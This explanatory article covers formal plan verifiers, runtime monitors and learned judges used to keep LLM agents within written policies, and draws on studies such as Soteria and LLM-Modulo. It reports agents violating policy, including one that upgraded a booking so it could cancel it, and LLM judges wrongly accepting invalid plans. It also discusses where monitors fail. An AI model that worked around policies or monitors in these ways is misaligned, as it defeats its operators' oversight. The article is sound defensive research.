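# Combining Formal Verifiers with Learned Judges to Guarantee Plan Safety

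## What is a plan verifier, and how does it differ from a learned judge?

A plan verifier is a program that uses logic to decide whether a proposed plan obeys a written rule. It is used in systems where a learned model, usually a large language model (LLM), proposes a plan and a separate component accepts or rejects it before the system acts. Engineers use this design for robots and for software agents that book flights, move money or edit files. The separate component can also be a learned judge, a second model that estimates whether the plan is acceptable. Both give a yes or no answer, but a verifier's yes is a proof that the plan obeys the rule, given a description of how the world behaves, while a judge's yes is an estimate, and how far to trust it depends on how the judge did on earlier cases.

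### An agent asked to cancel a flight

*τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, includes an airline whose agent looks up, books, changes and cancels reservations by calling software tools. Under the airline's policy, the agent must hand a cancellation request to a human if the passenger has already flown any part of the trip. Otherwise, it may cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the passenger has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The cancellation tool doesn't check these rules, so if the agent calls it on a partly flown trip, the tool cancels the reservation without returning an error.

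Agents do break such rules when the policy text in their instructions is the only safeguard. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested an agent built on a 26-billion-parameter model in this airline setting, and 234 of its 353 state-changing calls (66.3%) violated a clause of the policy. The figure falls to 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the clause on customer confirmation.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, use the same airline to show a verifier at work on the request "Cancel reservation RES123". The LLM that drafts a response is the planner. Its draft is the plan, here a small flowchart in a restricted programming language: look up the reservation, compute the hours since booking, cancel if the number is 24 or less, decline otherwise. The specification is the policy rewritten as formulas. The rule about flown flights becomes, in lightly simplified notation:

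```
for all c : Cancel-Resv.  there exists c' : No-Flown.
    c' before c  and  c'.reservation = c.reservation  and  c'.result = true
```

That is, every call that cancels a reservation must follow a call to the flown-flights check on the same reservation, and that check must have found no flown flights.

The verifier also needs an environment model, a formal description of how the world or the tools respond to actions. He and colleagues write a contract for each tool, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the output. Their verifier follows every branch of the plan and logs the calls on it, including their order and arguments. At the end of each branch, it uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to try to prove that the formula holds. On the branch that cancels, the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights. The formula is false there, so the verifier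 rejects the plan before the agent has called any tool and returns the failed formula so that the planner can repair its draft.

A learned judge in the same position receives the proposed call, its arguments and the policy in English, and classifies the call as compliant or not. He and colleagues tested one using NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, with the same LLM as agent and judge. Across four LLMs, 60% to 82% of the 50 airline tasks ended without a violation, compared with 58% to 82% with no guard, so the judge made no difference for the strongest model. With Soteria, the figure was 100% for all four LLMs.

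The 100% score against the written rules is roughly what Soteria's design should produce, because the formulas it enforces are also used to count violations. The researchers also corrected some mis-encoded formulas and added missing ones while auditing their results. The judge's score is more informative because the design doesn't determine it in advance.

### Sound, complete and useless

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a plan that violates the specification, assuming its environment model is correct. It is complete if it accepts every plan that satisfies the specification. Either property is trivial to achieve without the other, since a program that rejects every plan is sound but useless, and one that accepts every plan is complete.

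The first kind of failure occurs in practice. Yu and colleagues had an LLM turn a policy document into blocking rules. One clause required authenticating the user before any action, and the LLM turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication had taken place. The blocked tools included the two lookups that perform the authentication, so the rule prevented any policy violation but left every conversation permanently stuck.

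Designers often give up some completeness to keep soundness. Soteria's encoding requires every path to end, so it rejects any plan that contains a loop, even though a plan that repeats a harmless lookup might break no rule. He and colleagues also give the prover ten seconds per state, which may be too short to prove a true formula. So when such a tool rejects a plan, it has failed to find a proof but has not necessarily found a violation.

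Soundness and completeness compare a verifier with its written specification. False acceptance and false rejection compare any checker, whether verifier or judge, with what is actually safe. A false acceptance is the acceptance of an unsafe plan, and a false rejection is the rejection of a safe one. A sound verifier can still accept an unsafe plan if its specification allows that plan. In one unguarded run, He and colleagues observed an agent upgrade a reservation to business class and then cancel it, since business tickets qualify for cancellation. They count the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit, although the benchmark's own scorer gave the run full marks. If the specification tested only the cabin class at the moment of cancellation, a verifier that was sound with respect to it would accept this plan.

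### What a guarantee says

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which sets out a general framework for such systems, builds a guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and the assurance is that the system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model". For an agent that acts through tools or motors, it helps to split the small print into four conditions:

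1. The specification is right. The formulas capture what the people behind the policy meant.
2. The environment model is right. Tools and surroundings respond to actions in the ways the model allows for.
3. The facts are right. The true-or-false inputs that the verifier reads, such as "no flight on this reservation has been flown", match reality.
4. Every action passes through the verifier. The planner has no other route to the world.

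If a sound verifier accepts a plan and all four conditions hold, no execution of the plan violates the specification. The last three conditions already ensure that no execution violates the formulas as written, even if they are badly written. The first condition ensures that the formulas are worth obeying. A verifier assumes all four conditions, so the evidence for them has to come from somewhere else.

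The first assumption that He and colleagues list for their proofs is that the environment model is correct, meaning that each tool's result satisfies its contract whenever the inputs meet the precondition. At run time, they compare every tool result with the contract and abort on a mismatch, because a broken contract voids the proof. This check catches a wrong model only after the tool has been called.

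The third condition concerns the labelling function, which turns raw text, sensor data or tool output into the facts that a specification refers to. Yu and colleagues restrict theirs to tool results and what the user has typed. They exclude the model's own statements, so an agent cannot satisfy the flown-flights rule by claiming to have checked. This removes one source of false facts, but an error in the airline's database would still get through.

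The fourth condition is easy to break by accident. In Soteria's usual mode, the executor is an LLM that treats the verified plan as guidance and may depart from it. He and colleagues found that, on the airline tasks, verifying plans before execution reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. They explain that violations can survive because some plans never fully pass verification, or because the executor strays from a plan that did. The full system, which also checks every call, had no violations with either model.

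Both the method and the fourth condition are decades old. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare set out rules for proving that if a precondition holds before a piece of code runs, a postcondition holds after it. The tool contracts above have the same form. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different clearances, describes a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to reach data or other programs against a list of what that user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, which is the fourth condition, and it must be small enough to analyse completely. Anderson applied this test to a Honeywell operating system of the day, which failed because it suspended its memory checks while most of its own code ran on a user's behalf, and because at 200,000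 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse. The requirements that the monitor be tamper-proof and small concern whether anyone can trust the checker itself. For a modern plan verifier, that means trusting the prover and the code that translates plans for it.

### What a judge's acceptance is worth

Anderson also wrote in the Air Force report that teams hired to break into a system can reveal flaws, but if they find none, the system's security is still unknown. The same limit applies to testing a learned judge. A judge has no proof of correctness, so testing is the only evidence of its reliability. Good test results support an estimate of its error rate, but only for cases like those tested.

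*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites one in which LLM judges of plans for embodied agents reached up to 90% recall and 100% precision, meaning that at best they missed one real fault in ten and raised no false alarms. The survey rates that study as having a high risk of bias. Even if the figures are accurate, they apply only to that study's plans and its four LLMs, and would have to be measured again for an airline, or for a planner that makes different mistakes. By contrast, if a verifier proves that every path of a plan satisfies the formula, the proof holds no matter which model wrote the plan, or whether that model was trying to get around the rule.

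Designers still want judges because much of what they care about has no formal definition. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* forbids the agent to give "subjective recommendations or comments", but no tool call corresponds to a subjective comment, and nobody has a formula for identifying one or for deciding whether a message misleads a customer. Yu and colleagues exclude everything the agent says from the scope of their rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes an LLM checker that reads the whole dialogue, reports that most of the requirements it generated for the airline concern the conversation. One example is that the user must confirm after seeing a full summary, which a checker that sees only the arguments of a call cannot test.

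How many rules can be checked deterministically depends on the policy and on how much effort people put into writing the checks. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, built a flight-booking test environment with 20 policies and wrote deterministic checks for 16 of them. During training, an LLM judge assessed the other four: whether the agent mentioned premium options, suggested a round trip, obtained explicit confirmation, and kept internal pricing to itself. Later, after a study with human labellers, they re-scored everything deterministically. Replacing the judge this way brings back the first condition, because a deterministic test for "explicit confirmation" has to rely on something observable, perhaps a yes in the customer's last message, and that may not capture what the policy meant. Many designs therefore keep both kinds of checker. In the LLM-Modulo framework that Kambhampati,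 Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose in *Position*, the guarantee rests on the formal critics alone, and LLMs may comment on style and preference.

### Before, during and after

Dantas and colleagues sort their 38 studies by when the checker runs. Of these, 15 check before execution, 8 at run time and 6 afterwards, while the rest have no defined time for checking.

Checking before execution covers the whole plan, including branches the agent may never take, and allows a plan to be rejected before the agent does anything irreversible. But it requires a complete plan, which many agents never produce because they choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one.

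Checking at each step suits those agents. Soteria's run-time component adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls, evaluates the relevant formulas on the extended record, and blocks the call if any formula fails. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a similar gate on the same airline, which refused 33 calls in 24 conversations, including 14 ineligible cancellations. Such a checker can evaluate only the past and the next action, unless it also has an environment model for looking ahead, as a shield does. For example, one rule that He and colleagues wrote for file-handling tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. When the agent writes the file, it has not yet broken the rule, so the checker has no call to block. A check on the plan can establish beforehand that every path to successful completion includes the read.

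A check after execution examines the finished trace, the recorded sequence of actions, inputs and results. It reveals the missing read and anything else that a step-by-step check had to leave open, but too late to prevent the harm. Logs are mainly used for audits and for measuring how well the earlier checks worked. In the survey by Dantas and colleagues, checkers rely most on LLM judges at this stage.

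## How do a planner and a verifier work together?

The simplest arrangement is a loop. The planner proposes a plan, the verifier accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection the planner tries again, usually with an explanation of what was wrong. LLM-Modulo, a framework Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a general version of this loop. Soteria, the system from the airline example, extends the loop with proofs that cover every branch of a plan and a second check while the agent acts.

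### The generate-test-critique loop

In LLM-Modulo, an LLM receives a problem description and writes a candidate plan. A set of checkers called critics then examines it. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible at its point in the plan or whether the plan stays within its resources. Soft critics assess style and the user's preferences, and may be LLMs themselves. Once all the hard critics accept a candidate, the system can return it. Until then, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the LLM tries again.

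For classical planning problems, the usual hard critic is VAL, a program that validates plans against a description in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The description lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. VAL steps through the plan, checking each action's preconditions and applying its effects, then checks whether the goal holds at the end. In Blocks World, a standard test problem about restacking coloured blocks, a plan might begin by picking up the red block while the blue one is on top of it. This violates the precondition that nothing is on top of the red block, so VAL reports the action and the unmet precondition.

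Many critics need the plan in their own format, and LLM-Modulo lets an LLM convert it. The LLM can make mistakes in this step, before the proof begins. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) describes a system in which an LLM translates each planning problem into a model and a temporal-logic formula for NuSMV, a program that checks such formulas exhaustively. If the translation is wrong, NuSMV checks a different plan from the one proposed. Some checks return "unknown" instead of "valid" or "invalid", and according to the paper, counting these as valid can inflate accuracy. A loop meant to be sound has to count them as rejections.

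The verifier's feedback can range from a bare "no" to a list of every error. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, compared three levels of feedback on 50 Blocks World problems, with GPT-4 as planner and VAL as critic. GPT-4 solved 74% with a bare "no" and 86% with feedback giving either the first error or all errors. They conclude that detail matters little, though a gap of six problems in 50 is too small to settle it. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, sent GPT-4 the same prompt repeatedly, with no feedback, until a sound verifier accepted an answer. This kept most of the gain from the more elaborate loops, so much of the benefit seems to come from having several attempts and a reliable way to pick out a correct one.

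### Soundness from the critics, completeness from the planner

The loop outputs a plan only if the hard critics accept it. If the critics are sound, the whole system is sound relative to the rules and models they use, regardless of how the LLM produced the plan.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested the loop with and without a hard critic, running it on 100 Blocks World problems once with VAL and once with GPT-4 judging its own plans. The loop solved 88 problems with VAL and 55 with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 40 for a single attempt without feedback. The failures under GPT-4 were also worse, because it accepted an invalid plan as correct in 38 of the 45 cases. With VAL, the 12 unsolved problems ended with no accepted plan.

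The system is not guaranteed to be complete. VAL accepts any plan that is valid in its model, but only if the LLM produces it. In the figures above, the loop solved 88% of the problems within 15 rounds. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve more than 99.9%, so on some problems GPT-4 kept producing invalid plans. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the controller vary its prompts to get different candidate plans.

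### Early results, and stronger planners

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports the first results for this kind of loop. The experiment gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL on 50 problems from each of three domains, all of which GPT-4 had failed at the first attempt. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the Blocks World problems (82%) and 35 of the problems in Logistics (70%), where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. It solved only 5 (10%) in Mystery Blocks World, which is the same puzzle with misleading names, such as "attack" for "pick up". The names make no difference to VAL, so the score was low because GPT-4 produced few valid plans.

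Kambhampati and colleagues present these percentages as GPT-4's performance in each domain. This understates how well the loop works, because the sample included only problems GPT-4 had already failed to solve. GPT-4 solved 34% of Blocks World problems at the first attempt. If the loop solves 82% of the rest, the total is about 88%, which matches the figure Valmeekam and colleagues measured on fresh problems.

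Travel planning was harder. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) used 180 requests for itineraries with limits such as budget and room type. Ten rounds of criticism raised the success rate of GPT-4-Turbo from 4.4% to 20.6%, and that of the older GPT-3.5-Turbo from 0% to 5%. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 1.6% with only the critics for explicit constraints, and 2.8% with only those for common sense, such as not repeating restaurants. A loop with fewer critics guarantees only the requirements that those critics test.

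*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on four scheduling tasks, used the benchmarks' own scoring code as critics. On trip planning, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3.4% to 40%. Any plan the loop returned had already passed the test that would later score it, so the guarantee held by design. The experiment therefore measured only how often the planner found an acceptable plan within ten rounds, and in 60% of trip-planning cases it found none.

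Planners have improved a great deal since then. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested LLMs on 360 new tasks modelled on an international planning competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. The claim in the LLM-Modulo paper's title that LLMs can't plan no longer holds for the strongest models.

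It still describes others fairly well. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 3 Flash alone solved 97% of Mystery Blocks World problems, but GPT-5.4 alone solved 33%. GPT-5.4 reached 100% when it wrote the PDDL description and left the search to a conventional planner. The four models in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) failed most tasks, though these needed only 2 to 30 actions. The most common fault was an action whose preconditions did not hold, which VAL detects. A better planner makes the loop faster and more complete, but it doesn't replace the critic. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and discarded the ones that failed, because an LLM's plans are not guaranteed to be valid.

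### How Soteria checks a plan with branches

In these tests, VAL checks a fixed sequence of actions in a world where it can compute every outcome. An airline agent can't know in advance what a database lookup will return, so its plan needs branches, and the verifier has to check all of them. Soteria's planner therefore writes each plan as a guarded transition system, a graph of states joined by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call and has a guard, a condition on the data gathered so far that must hold for the agent to take that transition. A plan ends in an accepting state if the task is done, or in a halting state if the agent can't safely continue.

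In simplified notation, the faulty cancellation plan from He and colleagues looks like this:

```
LOOKUP        resv = Get-Resv(rid)               -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time)    -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES   if hrs <= 24                       -> DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                          -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL     Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)           -> DONE
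```

The verifier has no value for `hrs`, since no tool has run yet. Instead it computes a formula for each state *s*, the symbolic state Σ(*s*), which describes all the values that the plan's variables could have there. Suppose a transition with guard *g* leads from *s* to *s′* and calls a tool with inputs *x* and result *r*, and that the tool's contract has precondition *P* and postcondition *Q*. Then

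```
Σ(s') = Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ Q(x, r)
```

In words, whatever held before still holds, the guard was true, and the tool behaved as its contract promises. If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". For the cancellation plan this gives:

| State | What holds on arrival | Cancellations so far | Flown-flights checks so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | the plan's own precondition | 0 | 0 |
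| CHECK_AGE | the same, plus the postcondition of Get-Resv | 0 | 0 |
| CHECK_RULES | the same, plus the postcondition of Hours-Diff | 0 | 0 |
| DO_CANCEL | the same, plus hrs ≤ 24 | 0 | 0 |
| DONE | the same, plus the postcondition of Cancel-Resv | 1 | 0 |
| NOT_PERMITTED | what held at CHECK_RULES, plus hrs > 24 | 0 | 0 |

Soteria then hands three kinds of proof task to Dafny.

1. Contracts. Every tool call must meet the tool's precondition, so Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* must imply *P*(*x*). If Cancel-Resv requires only a valid reservation number, the earlier lookup can establish that, and the faulty plan passes.
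2. Progress. The plan must not get stuck. Some combination of values must be able to reach each state that isn't an end state, and at least one guard must be true there whatever the values are. At CHECK_RULES the number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24, so the plan passes again.
3. Policy compliance. Every path to an end state must satisfy every policy formula. The faulty plan fails here.

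For the third check, the verifier adds bookkeeping variables that exist only in the proof. These are a step counter, a log of calls for each tool that a formula mentions, and a record of which tool results contributed to each variable. The verifier uses the last of these to check rules about where data comes from, such as a rule that a refund amount must derive from the reservation.

The rule about flown flights becomes a statement about these logs, where "before" means a smaller step number. The statement is trivially true at NOT_PERMITTED, because the cancellation log is empty there, and false at DONE.

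To repair the plan, it has to call the flown-flights check, branch on the result, and cancel only if the result is "true". Adding the call alone isn't enough, because the call can return "false" and the rule requires "true", so the statement would still fail on some executions. With the branch in place, its guard becomes part of Σ(DO_CANCEL), and Dafny can complete the proof.

The policy proof doesn't show that the plan is useful to the passenger. The plan above turns away everyone who booked more than 24 hours ago, including business-class passengers who could cancel under the airline's full policy. A plan that went straight to NOT_PERMITTED would also satisfy the flown-flights rule.

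Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. The planner can call these like tools, and the verifier relies on their contracts without checking their steps again. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the retry limit with the library, compared with 38 of 60 when the planner had to write everything out.

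If some checks still fail after the last retry, Soteria goes ahead with the plan that came closest to full verification and relies on its runtime monitor for the failed checks, whereas LLM-Modulo would return nothing.

### The monitor

The monitor, which checks each call before the agent makes it, uses the same policy formulas as the plan verifier. It needs no theorem prover because it checks actual values and a single history. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 straight after looking it up, the monitor finds no flown-flights check in the record, blocks the call and returns a message naming the missing step. The agent can then run the check and, if the result is "true", try the cancellation again.

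Meanwhile the agent sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in. If Hours-Diff returns 26, the branch that leads to cancellation disappears. Since the flowchart is only guidance, the agent can still look up a second reservation the passenger mentions. Soteria also has a strict mode, which runs only fully verified plans and blocks any call the plan doesn't provide for at that point. This mode would block the extra lookup, even though it breaks no rule.

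### The experiment

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 from the airline benchmark, 114 from a similar benchmark for an online shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tool calls. From Toolathlon, they chose tasks involving files, documents and the command line. They wrote 98 formulas and ran each task with four LLMs. They compared Soteria with an agent with no guard, the NeMo judge, and two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts.

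The table gives the safe success rate, the share of tasks the agent completed correctly without breaking a rule. Each cell shows the rate with no guard, with the judge, and with Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34 / 40 / 60% | 20 / 18 / 35% | 2 / 0 / 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 / 32 / 62% | 34 / 28 / 46% | 2 / 0 / 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 / 24 / 70% | 32 / 24 / 56% | 5 / 0 / 9% |
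| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 / 54 / 88% | 46 / 39 / 90% | 12 / 9 / 19% |

Soteria had the highest safe success rate in all twelve cases, including against the two rule-based monitors, and no run with Soteria broke a rule. The judge made results worse in the shop for all four models. One reason may be that the researchers set reasoning effort to low for models that had that setting, so they did not test the best judge available.

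Much of Soteria's gain in the shop comes from getting agents to act at all. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 made the expected change in only 57% of tasks that required one. When handling one exchange request, it gathered all the necessary information over 11 calls but then transferred the customer to a human. With a plan that specified the next step, the same model completed the exchange.

Soteria costs more than an unguarded agent in conversations because it writes a new plan at each turn. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost about 12.5 cents with Soteria, compared with 3.1 cents with no guard. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task is enough, Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent for all four models.

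### Does 100% conformance follow from the design?

The monitor's 100% score follows mostly from its design, since the same formulas block calls and count violations. Of the 98 formulas, 96 restrict a call by its own arguments or by what happened before it. If the monitor works as described, an agent can't violate any of these 96, even if it picks its calls at random. AgentSpec received the same rules translated into its own format and still let violations through in every case, so a rule-based monitor doesn't automatically score 100%, but it does when it can enforce exactly the formulas that determine the score.

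The other two formulas require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it. Blocking a call can't enforce these rules, so the absence of violations here is some evidence that the plans and the check at the end of the task worked. But the agents also had fewer chances to break these rules. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, wrote 281 files without a guard and 62 with Soteria.

He and colleagues revised the formulas during their audit, so the final set partly reflects the tasks on which they report the score. Both the monitor and the count of violations would miss any remaining mistake. For example, one airline formula accepts compensation of either $100 or $50 per passenger, regardless of whether the flight was cancelled or only delayed.

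The safe success rate is more informative, because blocking bad calls doesn't by itself complete any tasks. To find out where the gain comes from, He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. The first row here is the unguarded agent from the main experiment:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
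|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan, no guard | 34% | 29 | 28% | 25 |
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With plan verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans as well | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor as well | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verifying the plan had as little effect on safe success as on violations, raising it by two points for one model and not at all for the other. Adding the monitor brought the largest gain, 10 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 24 for Gemini 3 Flash. Because each part was added to the previous ones, the experiment did not test the monitor without plan verification. It therefore can't show whether the monitor would have done nearly as well with an unverified plan or whether, as He and colleagues argue, the verified plan lets an agent recover after a block.

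Soteria's lead over ordinary monitoring also narrowed in a repeat of the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini. Over five runs, with three planning retries instead of eight to save money, Soteria averaged 50.8% safe success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria again had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

On Toolathlon, safe success with Soteria ranged from 9% to 19%, or 4 to 8 of the 43 tasks. If violations are ignored, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 tasks without a guard and 8 with Soteria. Many of the rules that the unguarded runs broke are precautions, such as listing a directory before writing a file, and breaking one doesn't always cause harm. Opus broke none of these rules with Soteria.

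## Which safety properties can be stated formally?

Nearly all of Soteria's formulas restrict a tool call by its arguments or by what happened before it. Rules like these are fairly easy to write down and check. Deadlines and rules about where data ends up are harder. Nobody has a formula for some of the properties people want from an agent, such as honesty.

### Limits on a single action

The simplest rules concern one call at a time:

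```
always ( refund → amount ≤ 100 )
```

A runtime monitor can check the rule "every refund the agent issues is at most $100" from the call alone, because the amount is one of the call's arguments. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor called ContrAgent that has a fixed set of such tests, including whether an argument matches a pattern, whether its values lie in an allowed set, and whether the caller holds a permission. ContrAgent can also test a tool's result, but only after the tool has run, which is too late to stop that call.

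Even when the amount can't be determined before execution, the verifier can often bound it. In *clauz3*, a small open-source experiment, an agent writes a short Python program with a contract describing its side effects, and a prover checks the contract before anything runs. In one example, a user wants a bill paid, up to a cap. The program looks up the balance and pays `min(balance, $500)`, so the payment can't exceed $500 whatever the balance is.

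A dollar limit on each call still allows ten refunds of $100. To prevent that, the rule has to refer to a running total, as in clauz3's example of a program that may withdraw no more than $5 altogether. At runtime, the monitor keeps a counter and checks it before each call.

### Rules about order

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds time to ordinary true-or-false statements. Its main operators are "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", usually written G, F, X and U. A first attempt at a rule that approval must come before any refund might be:

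```
(not refund) until approval
```

There is a catch, because the standard "until" also requires the approval to happen at some point. A session in which the customer only asks about baggage would violate this formula. What people normally mean is:

```
( (not refund) until approval )  or  always (not refund)
```

In words, there is no refund before approval, and if approval never comes, there is no refund at all.

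A program can check such a rule by converting it into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as actions occur. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the "file read" state, which has no transition for sending, so it then rejects any attempt to send. The program only has to store the current state, however long the run gets.

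ContrAgent turns each of its formulas into an automaton, which it uses both to block calls during execution and to grade finished traces. A verifier can also run the automaton along every branch of a plan to check ordering rules before execution.

### Rules that connect data across steps

The approval rule above has a gap: it would accept a refund on one reservation after approval for another. A better rule names the reservation:

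```
for every refund(r, amount)
    there is an earlier lookup(r) that returned a price ≥ amount
```

Every refund must follow a lookup of the same reservation and must not exceed the price found there. Plain LTL can't express this rule for an unlimited number of reservations, because its basic facts are either true or false, and a fact such as "approval" doesn't carry a reservation number. Soteria therefore uses formulas that range over individual calls, as in the flown-flights rule. Xiao and colleagues keep plain LTL and do the matching outside the formula. Their monitor stores a value from an earlier event, such as the caller's identity, and tests whether a later argument equals it. This works well when a session concerns one reservation, but if there are several, the monitor needs a stored value for each.

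This property can also be checked both at runtime and before execution. At runtime, the monitor searches the record for a matching lookup. Before execution, the reservation number is not yet available, but the verifier can prove that the plan passes the same variable to both calls.

It is harder to check that the refund amount came from the reservation rather than just matching it. Soteria's plan verifier tracks where the amount came from. But if an LLM chooses each call as it goes, it carries the numbers in its context, so the record of calls shows only whether they match.

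### Deadlines

A rule with a deadline puts a time limit on "eventually":

```
always ( request → eventually, within 24 hours, reply )
```

A monitor with a clock can detect a violation of the rule that every request gets a reply within a day, but it may not be able to prevent one. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's theory by separating actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. If the agent hasn't replied by the deadline, the monitor has no action to block. By contrast, a rule that the agent may cancel only within 24 hours of booking is easy to enforce, since the monitor can block a late cancellation.

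A verifier can prove before execution that a plan meets a deadline only if it has an environment model that limits how long each step can take. Soteria's cancellation plan computes the hours since booking and then cancels. If the customer takes ten minutes to confirm between those steps, a booking that was just inside the cancellation limit may be past it when the plan cancels. A tool contract that covers only inputs and outputs doesn't rule this out.

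### Where data may go

Suppose an agent may read a company's inventory and may upload status reports to an outside site, but must never send the inventory there. One way to write this is to give every file a label:

```
always ( upload(file, site) → label(file) = public )
```

One safety property is that an agent may upload only public files. The difficulty is keeping the files' labels correct as data moves between them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that run shell commands. In its example, the agent uploads `report.txt`, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and uploads `report.txt` again. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor must allow the first and block the second. It does this by copying the inventory's "sensitive" label to `report.txt` along with the data. This also works if the agent first routes the inventory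 through several temporary files.

If the agent reads a sensitive file into its context, Tether raises the label on the context, and anything the agent writes afterwards inherits that label. Tether cannot determine which parts of the context influenced the new text, so it treats all of them as having done so. Similarly, if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having flowed between them, even if the contents are unrelated. This conservative approach avoids missing flows that Tether can trace, but it causes some false rejections.

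Sistla and colleagues check these rules at runtime, because the text of a shell command doesn't reliably show what the command will do. Tether runs each command on a disposable layer of the file system, holds back its network requests, and lets the effects through only if the policy allows them. For plans in a restricted language such as Soteria's, a verifier can trace how data flows before the plan runs.

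The label rule is stricter than its aim, which is that outsiders should learn nothing about the secret. Schneider explains that you can't tell from a single run whether this aim has been met. Whether an agent leaks anything by sending the number 7 depends on what it would have sent if the secret had been different. A monitor follows only one run, so it has to enforce a substitute rule strict enough to prevent leaks.

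### Safety, liveness and the limits of monitoring

Most of the rules above are safety properties, meaning that something bad never happens. The rule from earlier sections that an agent must read a file back after writing it is different, because it requires something good to happen eventually. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, give definitions that amount to the following, where a run may be finite or infinite:

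```
Safety:    every run that violates the rule has a finite beginning
           after which no continuation can satisfy it
Liveness:  every finite run has some continuation that satisfies the rule
```

"Never send the secret" is a safety property because nothing an agent does after sending the secret can undo the violation. "Eventually run an audit" is a liveness property because an agent that hasn't run an audit still can. Many rules combine the two. The first approval formula, with the strict "until", requires that no refund come before approval (safety) and that approval come at some point (liveness).

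Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. Schneider's example is availability. The rule that nobody waits forever for a resource is a liveness property, because no finite wait violates it. Setting a maximum wait makes it a safety property, since a violation can be detected as soon as that time has passed.

Schneider's main result concerns monitors that observe a run step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He shows that they can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

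1. The monitor judges each run separately, so the rule must be one that a single run can satisfy or violate.
2. The monitor doesn't know what comes next and the run may stop at any time, so it can't let a violation through in the hope that a later step will repair it.
3. If the monitor rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps.

Together, these conditions describe a safety property, but such monitors can't enforce every safety property. They can't enforce the reply deadline, for example, because there is nothing to block. Several monitors running together enforce all of their rules at once. Schneider's limit doesn't apply to plan verifiers, because he explicitly excludes theorem provers and other tools that analyse a program's possible futures. He leaves open how much more those tools can enforce.

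Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress actions and insert them later. They call this model an edit automaton. Suppose every transfer must eventually have a matching entry in a ledger. When the program attempts the transfer, the monitor holds it back but lets the program continue as if it had gone through. When the program writes the entry, the monitor releases both. If the program never writes the entry, the transfer never happens, so the visible run still obeys the rule.

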